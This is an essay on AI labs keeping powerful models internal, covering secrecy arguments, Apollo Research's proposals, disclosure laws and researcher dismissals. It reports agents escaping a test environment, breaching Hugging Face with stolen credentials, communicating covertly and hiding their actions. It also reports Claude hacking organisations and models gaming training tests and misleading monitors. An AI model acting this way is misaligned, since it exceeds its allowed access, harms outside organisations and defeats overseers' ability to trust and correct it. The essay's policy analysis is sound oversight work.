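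*The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that a company whose model can do research has little reason to sell competitors the same tool. Suppose a private model makes a company's research 1.5 times as fast as unaided work, while public models make its rivals' research 1.3 times as fast. Over six months, the company would gain 6 × (1.5 − 1.3) = 1.2 months of progress on its rivals, measured at the unaided pace. If the speedups were 10 times and 2 times, it would gain 48 months.

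The first case is closer to the present. Anthropic wrote in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026). But the reward for keeping a model private will grow as models get better at research.

The reward for stealing an internal model will also grow. Public models are older, so a thief who wants the most advanced model has to take an internal one. AI Frontiers adds that an intruder could instead sabotage an internal model, and any successors it helps train may inherit the damage. Companies have not always protected their models well enough for these risks. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Google stated that same year that Gemini 2.5 was "aligned with RAND SL2",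 a security level that is not meant to stop foreign states.

Internal use can at least reveal faults before the public encounters them, as it did with OpenAI's model for very long tasks. But in July 2026, when OpenAI published its account of pausing access to the model, it had already restored access several weeks earlier, too soon for outsiders to comment on whether the restart was wise.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

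Daniel Kokotajlo, first author of *AI 2027*, once favoured secrecy. Like Yudkowsky, he feared that openness would start an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or using AI to seize power. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he gives three reasons for changing his mind.

- He now thinks the race is happening anyway. Rivals will go about as fast as they can whether or not a developer announces its progress, and China's government will find out through spying. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.
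- He had thought of openness as all or nothing, when a developer can publish some things and protect others.
- He had hoped to prevent abuse of power by making sure that good people built AGI first. He now expects the situation to be so chaotic that even good people would be tempted.

He guesses that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first appears. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer while they use the system to build stronger ones, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. Practice in 2026 only partly fits this. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after wide internal use began, and it disclosed Model 2 although it had nothing to sell.

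His safety argument starts from how few people would be involved. In a secret project, a few dozen people would check whether the system is aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would choose which warnings to act on. For example, they might have to decide whether to rebuild a system so that people can monitor its thoughts, although that would take a long time and make the system much less capable.

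Developers can notice and fix some alignment failures, but others lead the system to hide the fault or resist the repair. Kokotajlo argues that once a system is more capable than its makers and has wide permissions inside the company, a single failure of this second kind could be catastrophic, and that a rushed project should expect several. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that the people in charge believe is aligned.

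If the system turns out to be aligned, the same few people could have unprecedented power. They might use it to take over the government, or for something smaller, such as avoiding a trial over their earlier reckless decisions. Kokotajlo expects company leaders to tell the White House even if their motives are bad. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew would see the whistleblower as a traitor. The president would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, since any one could leak.

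As a remedy, he wants company leaders to promise publicly that they will not build AGI in secret, and he proposes rules that would make it hard to break the promise:

- Once its models pass a set score on certain tests, a company publishes the best scores of its internal models.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers get closely monitored access to every model the company still uses internally.
- The company publishes a *safety case*, a structured argument that its work does not endanger the public, and keeps it up to date.
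- Employees may criticise the safety case in public without asking the company first.

The weights would stay secret. Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner, but he expects 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to go into checking the models and the arguments that they are safe.

His claim that rivals already race as hard as they can is the hardest to accept, because news of a success can persuade a hesitant competitor to start. One commenter on the essay raised this objection about American companies, which presumably spy on one another less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Published scores would help rivals choose a research direction and persuade investors, and wider access to the model would let them train their own models on its answers.

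Another commenter replied that people in the industry and their investors probably already know roughly what is happening, while the public can dismiss rumours as hype. A rule that applied to every company would also prevent any one of them from gaining by staying silent. This is a good answer for steady progress that insiders can predict, but a weaker one for a surprising discovery, which a published score might reveal to everyone at once.

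A misaligned system that wanted to avoid detection would have its own reason to prefer secrecy, and a third commenter suggested that it could persuade its developers to abandon earlier promises of openness. Rules that outsiders can enforce, adopted before such a system exists, would be harder to abandon.

### Would openness spread power?

The most basic objection in the comments is that publicity does not change who chooses the system's goals. If the developer keeps quiet, its leaders choose them. If they tell the president, the president can take over. If they go public and try to organise a democratic decision, the government may take control of the process, or the result may be close to random because, the commenter argues, nobody has a reliable way to combine the preferences of all humanity. That would leave only the choice to trust a small group, accept an unpredictable process or stop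 building superintelligence.

This shows that publishing test scores would not give the public a vote. But Kokotajlo claims only that a small group is less likely to seize extreme power if the rest of society knows what it is building. Legislators, courts and employees cannot resist a plan they don't know about. They also need enough power to resist it, so disclosure is most useful while the systems are still weak enough for existing institutions to restrain.

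### Apollo Research's rules for internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes controls that depend less on the public. The paper, written for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, concentrates on two dangers. In the first, a company unknowingly lets a *scheming* model, one that covertly pursues its own goals, take over parts of AI research, where it can gather resources and influence later models. In the second, AI-driven research gives the company so much unnoticed power that it can disrupt democratic institutions.

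They recommend several layers of protection, because any single one may fail:

- Test a model for scheming before employees use it, and extend the company's safety policy to internal use.
- Set rules for who may use the model and for what, with more access for people who need it.
- Create one team to supervise internal use and a separate board to oversee its decisions.
- Give selected employees and government agencies a description of the model's abilities, test results and safeguards before internal use begins.
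- Prepare emergency plans with the government.

Stix and colleagues would give sensitive information to a small, cleared audience, whereas Kokotajlo would give much of it to the public. The smaller audience reveals less to anyone trying to copy a model, but it leaves the knowledge with roughly the people Kokotajlo worries about. Companies may accept this approach more readily, since Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer help with energy and security in return.

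The comparison with other dangerous industries supports some safety rules for models kept inside the company. A laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens has to follow safety rules even if it sells nothing. By contrast, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, although the company's November 2026 rules added a review before employees use a new model.

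### What the law requires developers to disclose

The Apollo report examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union. In most, regulators could read "deploy" as covering more than public or commercial release. Newer rules deal with internal use more directly, though unevenly.

| Rule | What it requires | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use; regular summaries of any assessments of that risk; reports of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | The public gets the framework; a state emergency office gets the summaries and incident reports in confidence |
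| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A published safety framework; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The public gets the framework; the state gets the incident reports |
| The EU code of practice, which companies choose to sign | Risk assessment throughout a model's life; a safety report when the company puts the model on the market | Mainly the European Commission's AI Office |

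SB 53's main requirements apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Their frameworks have to explain how they handle the risk that a model used internally could get around human oversight. The summaries are due every three months by default. But a developer has to publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to outsiders, so the law did not require one for Model 2.

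The EU's AI Act largely exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes, unless those processes affect people's rights or are essential to a product or service. Writing code and training data for a commercial product could arguably count as essential, so it is unclear whether a model like Model 2 would be exempt.

These rules also let developers decide much of the timing and detail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that its risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted in April that the US federal government required no transparency from AI companies.

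### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They did this to get information that would help them complete a task, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The agents also communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done.

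At least one unreleased model was involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Withholding it from customers did not prevent the attack, which came from OpenAI's own testing. Not releasing a model stops customers from misusing it, but does not contain a model that acts on its own.

OpenAI let staff from the non-profit METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate from its offices. They had six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data To Outside AI-Safety Group*. In their August report, which revealed the scale of the attack, they called the investigation "brief".

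OpenAI's disclosure helped its main competitor, Anthropic, find similar faults. Two days later, on 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its own test records and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. A follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, points out that the first incident went undetected for about three months and that nothing in the company's answers suggested its systems would have caught it.

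Such incidents are easy to miss. Mowshowitz notes that Claude had unintended internet access 141,006 times in that evaluation. A random sample of 1,000 of those cases would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of the three break-ins. Outside evaluators therefore need good search tools and enough time, as well as permission to enter the building.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

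On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its technical contact for the METR investigation. Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face case and co-written *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies took up the term in an open letter in July.

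The trouble reportedly began in September, when a press article about Astra described a design that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected a leak. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher.

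OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company wrote that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also told NPR that there had been several violations and that they went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. The company did not say publicly what information the researchers had mishandled.

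The researchers dispute OpenAI's account, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak, whose job was to talk to METR, wrote that OpenAI gave him one reason, the way he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang was accused of opening an executive's email, and replied that the access came from earlier work and that the IT department had not removed it.

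Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three denied leaking to the press and wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking to outside colleagues. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with these recommendations.

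Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them just for privacy. OpenAI had good reason to protect its designs, especially since authorities had recently arrested a man accused of bugging its meetings. It may also have legal reasons not to publish evidence about former employees. But without that evidence, its remaining staff have to guess which conversations could get them fired.

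The letter also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). Clear rules would help even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. SB 53 doesn't fill the gap, because its protections cover safety staff who warn the authorities or responsible people inside the company about catastrophic danger, and don't mention outside evaluators.

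### The November reports on unreleased models

The number of powerful models that only employees can use may grow. On 24 November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal discussions. According to Yeni Şafak's *Models seen as too powerful to release*, some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

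The employees had two main worries. One was that as models get better at passing the tests used in training, they also get better at cheating on them, sometimes by getting around safeguards. The other was that the most advanced models show less of their reasoning, or give misleading explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them.

The sources were anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of two large companies. But outsiders had already seen some of what unreleased models could do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and another unreleased model helped OpenAI produce proofs for hundreds of problems. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that found it, but checking a model's honesty requires access to the model.

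The companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Business Today describes another option, which is to offer them only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Copiers would then have fewer answers to collect, but some outsiders could still see how the models behave.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and that it may slow down or hold a model back even at a cost. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos para lanzarlos* (2026) notes that neither company had announced it would stop releasing models.

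Anthropic's own undetected incidents show that it is right about the limits of internal use. A model too deceptive to sell is probably also too deceptive to trust with a company's code, training data and safety research. A company that keeps such a model internal would therefore need stricter controls on how employees use it, which customers and rivals could not observe.

### What helps a copier and what helps an overseer

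A developer can protect itself from copiers without hiding everything from the people who check its work, because the two groups mostly need different information.

| Information | Value to a copier | Value to an overseer | Who should probably get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very high: the complete model | High for close study, but an overseer can study them on the developer's computers | Nobody outside the company should get a copy |
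| Training methods and model designs | High, especially for a well-funded rival | Sometimes high, for example if a design hides reasoning | A few evaluators bound by strict rules |
| Capability scores | Moderate: they show what is possible | High: they show what society has to prepare for | The public, with a short delay for surprising results |
| Incident reports | Low without technical details | High: others can look for the same fault | The public, as soon as it is safe |
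| Safety arguments | Low if they leave out the methods | High: outsiders can find mistakes | The public, with limited redactions |

Each additional reviewer may find a fault but may also leak. If each person has the same 0.1% yearly chance of leaking as in the need-to-know example, and an independent 2% chance of spotting a particular fault, going from 30 reviewers to 300 raises the chance of finding the fault from 45% to 99.8%, and the yearly chance of a leak from 3% to 26%. A 26% chance would be unacceptable for weights, but a leak hardly matters for a safety argument that the company could have published anyway. In practice, reviewers who read the same document may all miss the same fault, so the benefit is smaller than this calculation gives.

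Published safety arguments have already proved useful, allowing an outside reviewer to identify flaws without needing secret training methods. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated AI research was low, relying partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing.

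Model designs are difficult to disclose because an overseer needs to know whether Astra's design hides the model's reasoning, but the disclosure could also show rivals how the design improved performance. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic agreed in October to give METR staff access similar to an employee's, but excluded model architectures because of the high risk of leaks. A developer could instead publish how often its monitors catch misbehaviour under the old and new designs. Someone independent would still have to confirm that the comparison was fair, and at least one trusted evaluator may need to see the design to do so.

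Redactions need a similar check, because a company could hide an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret. METR reported that OpenAI had redacted some of its findings from a pilot with embedded researchers. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts its published safety documents to describe the kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years. An evaluator who has read the full version could also tell the public whether the redacted parts would change the conclusion.
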